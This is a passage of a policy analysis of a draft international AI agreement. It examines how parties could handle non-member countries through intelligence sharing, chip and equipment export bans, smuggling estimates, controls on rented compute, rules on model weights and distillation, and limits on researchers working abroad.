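A second source reduces false alarms. Suppose a country has one hidden AI site and 200 other large, steady users of electricity. If image analysts wrongly flagged 2 percent of those users, they would produce four false alarms and at most one correct one. If a second source independently had the same error rate, and only sites flagged by both sources counted, the expected number of false alarms would fall to 0.08.

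If the country refuses to answer, the parties learn less than they would from a member's refusal. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement can define failure to cooperate with verification as a violation in itself, but a non-party has accepted no such rule. It may be protecting military or commercial secrets unrelated to training. The parties could reasonably respond to a refusal by watching the site more closely and withholding further chips, since they can reverse both steps if their suspicion turns out to be wrong. Using force would require much stronger evidence, including evidence of what the chips are doing.

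### Who watches and who pays

Article X of the MIRI draft encourages parties to help detect dangerous AI activities in non-parties and to support each other's monitoring, but it doesn't require them to. Scher and colleagues explain that giving the technical body its own intelligence service would be unprecedented, and that every party already has a strong motive to watch for superintelligence. That motive may be weaker than they expect. With a cap as low as 10^24, most of the projects discovered would threaten nobody, and the United States might be reluctant to expose a site in the Gulf that American companies operate.

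The United States and China would do most of the monitoring, since they have the largest intelligence services. This is awkward because the draft requires the technical body to pass everything it receives to both countries. If Japan reported a site, China would receive the details. If the United States supplied a very sharp image, China would learn how much detail American satellites can capture. Intelligence services usually share material on condition that the recipient does not pass it on without permission. The draft's commentary cites this practice as a precedent, but the draft's sharing rule does not allow it.

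The International Atomic Energy Agency has used images and documents from its members, including in the case of Iran's undeclared enrichment. But Iran had accepted inspections, so the agency could then ask for access. The AI body would have no right to request access in a country outside the agreement.

Commercial images avoid much of the secrecy problem and cost little compared with the clusters. Monthly images of 500 known sites, each image covering 25 square kilometres, would add up to 150,000 square kilometres a year. At $15 to $300 per square kilometre, they would cost between $2.3 million and $45 million a year. If the United States and China were the only members and split the bill by their shares of AI compute, the United States would pay 88 percent, so it might prefer an equal split.

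A drafter could replace part of the encouragement with a limited duty:

> Each Party shall require companies in its jurisdiction to give the technical body their records of AI chip sales to non-Parties since 1 January 2022. Each Party shall report any cluster in a non-Party that it believes exceeds 10,000 H100-equivalents, and may withhold its sources and restrict who receives the report. The technical body shall use its common budget to buy satellite images of reported sites.

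The duty to hand over sales records is the most valuable part, because inspectors can check a company's books. The duty to report clusters is harder to enforce, since nobody can prove what an intelligence service knew. The drafter would also have to amend the rule that the United States and China receive everything in order to let parties restrict their reports. Both countries would probably resist unless the restriction covered only sources and methods.

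## Bans on exporting chips and chip-making equipment to non-parties

The companies whose sales records would help the parties find a cluster could also refuse to supply one. Under Article VI of the MIRI draft, no party may sell or transfer AI chips, or the equipment for making them, unless the technical body authorises and tracks the transfer. The test depends on the product and the destination:

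| Product | Within or between parties | To non-parties |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumption of approval | Presumption of denial |
| Equipment for making AI chips | Consensus of the Executive Council | Presumption of denial |
| Other advanced chips and the equipment for making them | No restriction | Only with the technical body's authorisation |

Under a presumption of denial, the licensing authority refuses an export unless there is a special reason to allow it. The draft gives no examples of such a reason. The article also lets the Executive Council cap the number of AI chips made each year, so that no member can stockpile chips, withdraw and train a prohibited system before the others react.

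### How the clauses work

The ban on chip sales depends on where the chips go, regardless of who buys them. An American cloud company that wanted chips for its own data centre in Malaysia would face the same presumption of denial as a Malaysian buyer. If the United States and China were the only members, buyers in Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands would face it too. American companies cannot make AI chips in quantity without products from those three countries, which could respond by withholding memory or chip-making machines. The ban is therefore workable only once the main suppliers have joined or have made an arrangement like the one proposed for Taiwan.

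Scher and colleagues treat equipment more strictly than chips because chips are useful for a few years, while a factory can go on producing them for many. A country that imports machines able to make 50,000 chips a year could have half a million after ten years, and none of them would appear in a foreign company's sales records. Scher and colleagues worry most about a country that joins, builds a chip industry with the other members' help and then leaves. The Council would therefore assess the risk of diversion or withdrawal before approving a sale.

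The equipment rule applies to sales within a member's borders as well as sales between members. An American toolmaker would need China's consent to supply a factory in Arizona, and a Chinese toolmaker would need American consent to supply one in Shanghai. Each government could therefore freeze the other's chip industry at its present level. China's factories are behind, so it has much more to lose and would probably refuse the clause as written. A drafter could limit the consensus rule to cross-border sales and rely on the production cap for domestic ones.

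The article lets parties trade equipment for non-AI chips freely, but some production lines make both AI chips and smartphone processors. A buyer could therefore claim that a new machine was for phone chips. To close this gap, the annex should classify equipment by what it can make, regardless of the buyer's stated purpose.

The other gap concerns high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip. The technical body would monitor the factories that make it, but the export ban lists only AI chips and chip-making equipment. Memory sold separately might count as an "other" advanced chip, which the technical body could license without a presumption of denial. A non-party that makes its own processors may need this memory more than anything else.

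The draft doesn't specify the production cap, which should let members replace old chips and expand modestly. About 53 million H100-equivalents have been sold so far. If members replaced a quarter of them each year, they would need about 13 million annually, or 40 percent of this year's estimated sales. NVIDIA and its suppliers would resist a cap near that level.

### Certification and a common list

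The Secure Chips Agreement would deny a country advanced chips only if the proposed international agency had not certified its regulation of frontier AI. Belfield would first have chipmakers give each advanced chip a unique identity, auditors check its chain of custody at random, and designers add security features to the hardware. The agreement is gentler than the MIRI draft because a country could gain access to chips by regulating its own developers. But the agency would have to judge how well each country enforces its rules, which is harder than checking whether it has ratified a treaty.

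Scher and Thiergart value export controls mainly as an aid to verification. If controls keep AI chips concentrated in a few countries, fewer governments have to cooperate with inspectors. Their approach also requires distinguishing AI chips from other chips, as American export controls already do. Supplier countries would need to share one control list, because buyers would otherwise go to the supplier with the shortest list.

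A list based on chip performance also encourages companies to design chips that fall outside it. NVIDIA developed the H20 chip to comply with American limits. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, before the United States restricted them in April 2025. The MIRI draft's licensing of other advanced chips would cover chips like the H20 if the technical body counted a buyer's total purchases as well as each chip's speed.

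### Who makes AI chips

Export bans could work because a few companies control several steps in making an AI chip. Belfield finds that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, while in the nuclear trade each good controlled for its possible military use has between 6 and 59.

American companies dominate AI chip design. NVIDIA's chips accounted for more than 66 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), and Google, Amazon and AMD designed most of the rest. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* reports that TSMC controls nearly all of the advanced packaging that joins processors to memory.

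| Step | Companies | Home countries | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | NVIDIA | United States | Over 66% of AI computing capacity |
| Advanced processors | TSMC | Taiwan | About 90% |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | Nearly all |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | Most of the supply |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | All |

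The coalition can stop an outsider from making advanced chips by fully controlling one essential production step, but stopping it from buying them requires every country whose companies sell them. The United States is indispensable for blocking sales. Taiwan must join the coalition or be covered by a separate arrangement, because its factories could otherwise make chips for a non-party's designers.

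The Netherlands matters most in the long run, because a country without ASML's machines could still buy finished chips but would struggle to build a leading chip factory. Japan supplies chemicals and coating machines that the same factories need. South Korea would be the most dangerous of these countries to leave out of the agreement, because Samsung can make advanced processors as well as memory, and could use its existing equipment to produce AI chips for South Korea or other non-parties.

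A coalition to deny chips to non-parties therefore needs at least Belfield's five suppliers: the United States, South Korea, the Netherlands, Japan and, in some form, Taiwan. TSMC is building factories in Arizona, Japan and Germany, which will reduce dependence on Taiwan, but most of its plants are still there.

### If China stays outside

Those five could deny advanced chips to almost any country except China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips this year, with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s, and that NVIDIA will sell 5.9 million, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. Even at the ends of Epoch AI's confidence intervals most favorable to Huawei, its chips would have only 6 percent of the computing power of NVIDIA's.

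High-bandwidth memory is the main constraint on Huawei's output. About half of this year's Huawei chips use a slower type of memory. Another third depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or obtained through smuggling, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of NVIDIA's through 2028. Chinese factories also lack ASML's most advanced machines, so Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030. McGuire argues on similar grounds in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei cannot catch up and that the United States should keep its controls.

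This gap preserves an American lead, but it does not make a training limit credible. In theory, all of this year's Huawei chips working together could match one of today's largest training runs in about three and a half months. Huawei's less mature software would slow the run, though probably not by years. China would also have the millions of H100-equivalents it already owns.

China could also supply other countries. Filling the third country's data centre would take about 6 percent of Huawei's output this year. China has few chips to spare, but it might find a small export politically worthwhile. The coalition's ban would raise costs and cause delays for other holdouts even if China stayed outside the agreement. If China joined, Huawei would have to refuse them too, and a non-party would have nowhere to buy a large supply of new AI chips.

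### American controls since 2022

The United States has tested chip denial for four years, mainly against China. The Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended the controls to most of the world through the AI Diffusion Rule, which placed countries in three tiers:

- The United States and 18 allies could buy advanced chips with few limits.
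- Most other countries faced licences and national caps, typically about 50,000 H100s through 2027, with exceptions for approved companies.
- China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none.

In *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (2025), SemiAnalysis expected the rule to disrupt plans in Malaysia, India, Brazil and the Middle East. It thought total chip shipments might not fall, however, because large American companies could build elsewhere or operate abroad under licence. Industry and allied governments protested against the rule, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it.

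The export rules left a gap around foreign subsidiaries. Quartz (2026) describes a Reuters report on whether Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to get advanced chips without licences. The Commerce Department responded with guidance that its spokesperson said clarified requirements dating from 2023, though some companies had evidently read those requirements differently.

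Policy on direct sales to China changed even more often. The administration restricted the H20 in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July, but China then discouraged its companies from ordering NVIDIA's chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip. The Institute for Progress (2026) estimated that the resulting rule could permit exports of up to one million chips, which together would have about four times the computing power of the chips China could manufacture this year. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* cites a similar estimate of 900,000 chips.

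Few of these chips have reached Chinese buyers through official channels. Chinese customs stopped the shipments and the government began approving purchases case by case. The Financial Times reported that only about 20,000 chips had cleared in more than half a year. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) finds that the offer did not appear to weaken China's drive to build its own chips. A coalition should not assume that a holdout will accept any chips it is offered, since its government may prefer to protect its own chipmakers.

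Sales to the Gulf have grown under individual licences. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy up to 35,000 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. That many Blackwells would amount to well over 50,000 H100-equivalents, so each country could fill a data centre larger than the third country's.

The newest rule took effect on November 19. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule and restores licence requirements for several groups of countries, including the Gulf states. It also extends them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion to China. A separate provision covers data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

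In the five added countries, buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt from the licence requirement, though exporters must report those sales. The MIRI draft would ban the same sales in any of these countries that had not joined the agreement. The American exemption protects American business, but it relies on companies being able to keep control of chips that a foreign government could seize.

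Congress has also considered the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, which would require controlled AI chips to have a way of verifying their location after export. Any bill still pending when the new Congress meets in January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Location checks would help a coalition notice that chips had left their declared site, but would not help it recover them.

### How many chips get through

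Three estimates of chips smuggled into China overlap, but all have wide ranges:

| Estimate | Period | Middle estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank, based its estimate partly on a search of three Chinese online marketplaces, which found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' stated stocks implied about 100,000 H100s, a figure that CNAS considers unreliable. ChinaTalk extended the CNAS estimate to 2025, and Epoch AI used part of the same method, so the agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it appears.

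Epoch AI first added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases to get a median of 530,000. A second calculation, based on estimates of the number of sellers in China and the volume each handled, gave 700,000. The first calculation depends heavily on a guess that investigators detect about a quarter of the trade, with a range of 10 to 80 percent. Two cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the cloud company Megaspeed, account for almost 90 percent of the alleged total. Courts have not yet established most of the allegations.

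Newer evidence suggests that the trade has continued. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, reported in September that restricted NVIDIA chips were still reaching China. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips have reached China. That much power would run about 1 million H100s, or the equivalent of 1.7 million if the chips were as efficient as those at the largest American sites. No second source has confirmed the estimate.

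Epoch AI's median estimate is that about 3 percent of the AI compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025 had been smuggled into China. Under a training limit, the amount reaching a holdout would have to be much smaller. The parties would have a year to respond only if the holdout had no more than 256,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.8 percent of this year's estimated sales. Most holdouts have less money and fewer buyers than China, and under a US-Chinese agreement, Chinese investigators would help stop the smuggling. But the margin is small, and smuggled chips accumulate from year to year.

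The United States has enforced its export controls largely by prosecuting people after the chips were gone. The Justice Department's largest case, against Supermicro employees, concerns $2.5 billion of servers. A treaty should also make exporters account for chips after delivery and suspend sales to any buyer that cannot show where its chips are. As a fallback, Scher and colleagues suggest that if the parties could not prevent smuggling, they could ban the production of new AI chips altogether, but members would then lose the chips they need for permitted uses.

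### Whether the controls slowed Chinese developers

The controls have clearly made computing power scarcer in China. The country has the world's second-largest AI industry but only about a tenth of the world's AI compute. Smuggled chips have sold for perhaps one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which companies would be unlikely to pay if they had good substitutes. Limits on chip-making equipment and memory also explain much of Huawei's low chip output.

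The controls' effect on the best Chinese models is harder to show. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that America led by six months, which is a short lead given that China has about a seventh of America's chips. Chinese developers still had older imported chips, H20s, and chips rented abroad, so the controls' effect is not evidence of what a complete cutoff would do. Without the controls, the gap might have been smaller or might have closed.

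The controls may also have helped Chinese chipmakers win customers. Tom's Hardware reports that domestic companies delivered 1.65 million AI chips as NVIDIA's share of the Chinese market fell below 60 percent. The Institute for Progress's comparison implies that China can make about 250,000 H100-equivalents this year, far below Epoch AI's figure of 880,000 for Huawei alone. Epoch AI's total includes chips made with stockpiled foreign parts, which may explain some of the difference.

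The American experience suggests that a treaty's export bans could keep a determined country short of chips for years, especially if they cover chip-making equipment and memory. But the American controls did not keep China anywhere near the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP, which Chinese developers had passed by 2025.

### Nuclear and chemical precedents

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets its members sell nuclear material and specialised equipment to non-parties for peaceful purposes if international inspectors safeguard the material involved. A buyer could therefore accept inspections at an imported reactor and run a weapons programme elsewhere. India, which had not joined the treaty, tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied.

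The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees on common export rules but is not a treaty body. In 1992 its members agreed to supply buyers, except the five nuclear powers the treaty recognises, only if they accepted inspections at all their nuclear facilities. An AI coalition could copy this condition by selling chips to a non-party only if that country admitted inspectors to all its large clusters, including existing ones.

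The suppliers waived the condition for India in September 2008. The United States wanted closer relations with India and pressed the group's other members to agree, since the group decides by consensus. India promised to separate its civilian and military facilities, open the civilian ones to inspection and continue its pause in nuclear testing. It kept its weapons and did not join the treaty. Defenders of the exception point out that it brought more reactors under inspection. But it also let India use imported fuel for electricity and save its own uranium for weapons. Pakistan asked for similar treatment.

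A large market such as India or the UAE might expect the same from an AI coalition. The MIRI draft's presumption of denial would allow such a deal but not set its terms. The agreement should therefore state the conditions for an exception and give each exception an end date.

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how to treat products with many ordinary uses. It sorts chemicals into three schedules according to their danger and usefulness:

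1. Parties may not transfer Schedule 1 chemicals, which include nerve agents, to non-parties at all.
2. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses. Parties could sell them to non-parties for the first three years after the convention took effect in 1997, but not after that.
3. Schedule 3 chemicals are common in industry. Parties may sell them to a non-party if its government certifies the end user, the quantity and the peaceful use, and promises not to transfer them further.

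The three-year delay for Schedule 2 gave outside countries time to join before they lost a supplier. An AI agreement could hardly afford the same delay for chips, because buyers would fill warehouses during it. The certificates would suit the MIRI draft's licensing of other advanced chips, since phones, cars and hospitals in non-parties would still need them. A clause combining the two precedents might read:

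> No Party shall permit the transfer to a non-Party of AI chips, high-bandwidth memory, equipment that can make either, or parts, software and servicing for that equipment. The Executive Council may grant an exception for AI chips, for up to two years at a time, if the non-Party admits inspectors to every covered chip cluster on its territory. A Party may permit the transfer of other advanced chips if the non-Party's government certifies the end user, the quantity and the use, and undertakes to prevent any further transfer.

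The restrictions on parts and servicing would affect countries that already have advanced factories. Lithography machines need regular maintenance by specialists, so a factory cut off from its suppliers could lose output long before the machines wore out. The clause allows no exception for equipment, because the effects of exporting it would outlast any two-year permit.

### How quickly chips outside become less useful

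An export ban does nothing about chips that a non-party already has. Epoch AI finds that leading AI chips are used for frontier training for a median of 3.9 years after release, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years across designs. The H100 began shipping in 2022, so it is now close to the end of that period.

Chips can remain a threat after developers stop using them for their largest models. Developers replace old chips because newer ones do more work for the same money and electricity. A non-party that cannot buy newer chips cannot make that switch, but an H100 that still works will perform as many operations per second in 2030 as it does today. Whether a non-party's cluster can still exceed a fixed training limit therefore depends on how many of its chips fail.

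The table shows how long Malaysia, the UAE and Saudi Arabia would need to match one of today's largest training runs if they pooled the chips that still work. It assumes that they start with an estimated 1.6 million H100-equivalents in total and receive no more. The failure rates are also assumptions.

| Years without new chips | Chips left, 5% fail a year | Time to 8 × 10^27 FLOP | Chips left, 20% fail a year | Time to 8 × 10^27 FLOP |
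|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 million | 2 months | 1.6 million | 2 months |
| 3 | 1.4 million | 2 months | 820,000 | 4 months |
| 5 | 1.2 million | 2.5 months | 520,000 | 6 months |
| 10 | 960,000 | 3 months | 170,000 | 18 months |

Even at the higher failure rate, after five years of a fully effective ban, the three countries could still match today's frontier in half a year. Better training methods would shorten these times. The ban would keep their stock of chips from growing, which is valuable when the world's total is increasing 2.5-fold a year, but wear alone would take a decade or more to make a stock of this size harmless.

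Parties could lose much of the benefit of an export ban if non-parties stockpiled chips before it began. Huawei built up large stocks of foreign processors and memory in 2024 and 2025 as American controls tightened, and a non-party that followed the treaty talks would have months or years to do the same. The American rule of November 19 took effect on the day it was published, with 30 days allowed for qualifying shipments already on their way. An AI agreement could follow that example by applying its export ban provisionally from the day it is signed. Even then, the main supplier countries would need to limit sales to likely non-parties during the negotiations.

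## Rented compute, released models and researchers who move abroad

A non-party that cannot buy chips can still rent them. A developer there could open an account with a cloud company in Virginia and train a model without importing any chips. It could also download a model that someone else has trained, or hire the people who trained it. A ban on chip exports would not prevent any of this, so the agreement needs separate rules on non-parties' use of members' chips, models and experts.

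### Renting chips from members

The MIRI draft does not bar developers in non-party countries from renting chips in member countries. Scher and colleagues reason that the technical body monitors those chips whoever the customer is. A developer from a non-party would need the same approval as anyone else for a run above 10^22 FLOP, and the technical body would see its code and data. If this proves too permissive, they suggest that members could refuse to rent chips to non-parties, or even block their access to AI models over the internet.

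Renting out compute gives the coalition some leverage. A country that can rent compute has less reason to build a data centre that nobody monitors. A cloud company can also cut off a customer in minutes, whereas no one can recall an exported chip.

A holdout could, however, move its everyday AI work to rented chips and keep its own for training. If half of the third country's 50,000 chips were answering customers' questions, moving that work would double its training capacity. Monitoring is also better at detecting training than misuse of a finished model. Scher and colleagues concede that it is much harder to verify that an existing AI is not helping with dangerous research. In 2025 they thought models were not obviously good enough for this to matter, but that judgement is becoming dated. A holdout that cannot hire enough researchers might rent AI systems to do part of their work.

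A reasonable compromise would let non-parties rent chips to run existing models, but not to train models with more than 10^22 FLOP. Cloud companies would have to find out who ultimately controls each large customer, since a non-party could rent through a shell company in a member country. The drafter should also clarify Article I, which lets only members "own or operate" chips that would be dangerous if unsupervised. A strict reader could take that as a ban on renting such chips to non-parties.

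### Members' companies on non-parties' chips

The reverse case is harder to control. Suppose an American developer trains a model in the UAE, which has not joined. Article IV requires each member to prevent prohibited runs by "any entity within its jurisdiction". That covers the American company, but perhaps not a subsidiary set up under Emirati law. Where the article applies, a run above 10^22 FLOP needs approval from inspectors at the site, so it cannot be approved if the UAE does not admit them.

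The United States would still have to learn of the training run. The MIRI Technical Governance Team also worries that member countries might secretly move research to countries that nobody inspects.

The agreement could close the subsidiary gap by making each member country responsible for every company that its own companies control. It could also ban those companies from doing any training runs, however small, on unmonitored clusters. A data centre in a non-member country would then be worth less to its owner, because the leading developers could not train there.

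### American law on remote access

The United States has only just begun to control the rental of compute. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that its export rules did not cover cloud computing, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy NVIDIA's best chips could therefore rent them in Malaysia.

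The rule that took effect on November 19 narrows this gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau, China or another country under an American arms embargo. The requirement also applies if the companies' ultimate parent is in one of these places. The bureau will decide applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products.

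According to Morrison Foerster, "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed used in American export rules. That equals about 758 H100-equivalents, which could exceed 10^24 FLOP in 15 days at the speed the MIRI draft assumes. The rule adds together data centres that work as a linked whole. Under that wording, a customer might still stay below the threshold by renting 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators.

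The rule's most useful feature for a treaty is that the licence requirement still applies after the chips are delivered. A data centre that starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold years after its chips arrived needs a licence at that point. Sites that were already doing so have 90 days from the rule's effective date, until mid-February, to get one.

But the control applies only to exports, so it does not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States. A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced in June, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud providers report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026)). Reporting would be voluntary, and the bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

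The rule restricts the wrong customers for a US-Chinese coalition, because it mainly targets Chinese companies and lets a developer from the third country rent as much compute as it likes. China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). A coalition could keep the mechanism but apply it to customers whose countries have not joined.

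### Models that anyone can download

A model's weights are the numbers set by training. Once a developer publishes them, anyone with enough chips can run the model or train it further, and no agreement can take it back. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of them with public weights. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24.

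The MIRI draft caps further training of existing models at 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the limit for a new model, because existing models already have the benefit of earlier training. DeepSeek-R1 was trained with four times the computation the draft allows for a new model, so another 10^23 FLOP would add only 2.5 percent. Scher and colleagues accept that people will keep using public models, but they think members can prevent large modifications.

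Countries outside the agreement have not accepted this cap. A thousand chips in one of them could pass 10^23 FLOP in 28 hours. In a year, those chips could further train DeepSeek-R1 with nearly eight times the computation DeepSeek used to make it. Estimates of breakout time that assume training from scratch are therefore too long for a country willing to build on a public model.

The draft also leaves a gap in the rules for member countries, because it does not say whether compute from successive training runs is added together. A developer could train an existing model for 9 × 10^21 FLOP, just under the level that needs approval, then save the result and train it further in a new run. On 16 unregistered H100s, each run would take six and a half days, and twelve runs would pass 10^23 FLOP in about 11 weeks.

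The coalition can still control future releases, but none of the draft's fifteen articles expressly stops a member's company from publishing the weights of a model it already owns. One of today's largest training runs would occupy the third country's data centre for five years. If an American or Chinese company published the resulting model, the third country could download it instead. American law does not fill the gap. Last month's rule removed the export-control category for some model weights that the AI Diffusion Rule had created. A clause could cover both problems:

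> No Party shall permit any person in its jurisdiction to publish the weights of an AI model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, or to transfer them to a non-Party, unless those weights were public before this Agreement was signed. All training a model receives after signature counts towards a single total.

Chinese developers would give up more than American ones under this clause, because they publish more of their best models. The clause also would not prevent theft, so members would need security rules for the weights their companies keep private.

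### Training on another model's answers

Developers can copy some of a model's ability even if its weights stay private. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model and trains its own model to imitate the answers. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models in early 2025, and the dispute over Chinese companies training on American models' answers has continued in 2026. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict using it to build competing models.

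Outsiders cannot easily tell how much distillation has helped Chinese developers, because the companies do not disclose their training data. But if the accusations are even partly right, chip controls and private weights did not stop distillation.

A limit on training compute would not stop it either. Suppose a developer collects a million answers, averaging 5,000 tokens each, and trains a 32-billion-parameter model on them once. At six operations per parameter per token, the training takes 9.6 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a tenth of the level at which monitoring starts in the MIRI draft. Sixteen H100s could finish it in 17 hours.

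Distillation mainly helps a developer catch up, because a model trained to imitate another seldom goes far beyond it. If the agreement kept members' models at today's level, a holdout could use distillation to get closer to that level but would need its own research to pass it. A total ban on model access therefore seems excessive. It would cut off hospitals and schools in every country outside the agreement, and a determined holdout could still collect answers through customers in member countries. Members could instead require AI companies to identify their largest customers and to warn each other about accounts that seem to be gathering training data.

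### Researchers abroad

Under Article VIII of the MIRI draft, the technical body would class restricted research as either controlled, which members must monitor, or banned. Members must not assist banned research in any way, including by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires an employee in a second to operate chips in a third. Each country is responsible for its own part, so if the chips are in a non-party, the other two countries must still act.

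The MIRI team describes these duties as travelling with people, so that members "and their persons" could not lawfully help banned research anywhere. The draft itself is less clear. It binds members, and it makes them prohibit banned research by entities within their jurisdiction, but it does not mention citizens abroad. The Chemical Weapons Convention is explicit on this point, and an AI agreement could follow it:

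> Each Party shall make it an offence for its nationals, and for companies organised under its law, to conduct or assist Banned Research anywhere.

Arresting an offender abroad would be difficult. Extradition normally requires the act to be a crime in both countries, and a non-party that wants the research will not have banned it. The researcher would mainly risk arrest on returning home or travelling through a member country. Because the clause applies by nationality, it would also miss some researchers. If India stayed out, an Indian citizen could leave a laboratory in California and continue the work in Bangalore without breaking the clause. A Chinese citizen who settles abroad and takes another nationality automatically loses Chinese citizenship, so the duty attached to it would no longer apply.

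The duty works better through employers. In October 2022 the United States barred its citizens and permanent residents from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence. Equipment suppliers quickly withdrew American staff from Chinese factories to avoid risking a violation. A government project that recruited researchers directly would have less reason to comply.

### How many people matter

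Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that a few hundred of them are critical to frontier development. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with a huge computing budget. The wider pool is much larger, with about 70,000 people attending the top AI conferences.

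Members could realistically keep track of 5,000 people. The draft would let American and Chinese officials interview researchers, follow their job changes and place auditors in high-risk organisations. But because the field is small, a few departures could matter a great deal. The paper on DeepSeek-V3 lists 199 contributors, so a holdout might need to attract only 4 percent of the 5,000 for a team of that size. It could need fewer as AI systems take over more of the work.

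Paying researchers to do other work may be more effective than threatening them. The precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, which the United States, Russia and other governments set up in 1994 to give Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work. There is some evidence that such support helps. Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber's *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005) surveyed 602 Russian scientists and found that about a fifth would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran. Western grants made scientists significantly less likely to consider it.

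The MIRI team proposes similar funding to move AI developers into safer research. This would cost far more per person, because leading AI researchers, unlike many of the Soviet scientists, are not poor. Supporting all 5,000 at an assumed $1 million each would cost $5 billion a year, nearly twice the estimated cost of building the third country's data centre. Members could spend less by focusing on the few hundred people with the most critical knowledge, but these would also be the most expensive to keep, since a holdout could afford to offer them far more.

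### Academic freedom and the right to leave

A ban on teaching and publishing would restrict ordinary academic work, and its reach depends heavily on how banned research is defined. Article VIII of the draft agreement published online with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* restricts all research into AI methods beyond machine learning, as well as any improvement to frontier methods that makes AI more efficient to use. The MIRI draft is narrower. It restricts research that would materially advance progress towards superintelligence or undermine verification, and it exempts work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis.

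Even the narrower definition leaves researchers uncertain whether their work is restricted, because a training method invented for medical images may also improve a general model. The head of the technical body could also change the definition with immediate effect, as with the training thresholds, so a researcher might break the law by continuing an experiment that was legal a week earlier. The agreement should exempt knowledge that is already public, give researchers notice of changes and let them appeal to someone outside the technical body.

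American courts might still reject the ban on publishing. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether such secrecy rules violate freedom of speech.

The MIRI team wants members to discourage researchers with sensitive knowledge from visiting dangerous countries outside the agreement. Discouragement may be lawful where a general exit ban would not be. Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects everyone's right to leave any country, but it allows exceptions, including laws necessary for national security. The United States is a party to the covenant, while China has signed but not ratified it. Barring thousands of people from leaving because of what they know would be hard to justify as necessary, and it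 might persuade some of them to leave before the agreement took effect. Requiring licences for particular jobs abroad, and only for people who recently worked on frontier training, would restrict far fewer people and leave them free to travel.

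## Trade restrictions on non-parties

A coalition can also make staying outside the agreement expensive, even for a country with no large cluster. The MIRI Technical Governance Team suggests that members ban AI services developed in non-parties and restrict the inputs and raw materials that non-parties' AI industries need. Part of its reasoning is that developers outside the agreement could spend less on safety and monitoring and undercut members' companies, which would then have a reason to lobby against joining. These measures could only change a government's mind about staying out or reduce the income that pays for its clusters, and neither would stop a particular training run.

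### What regulators would have to check

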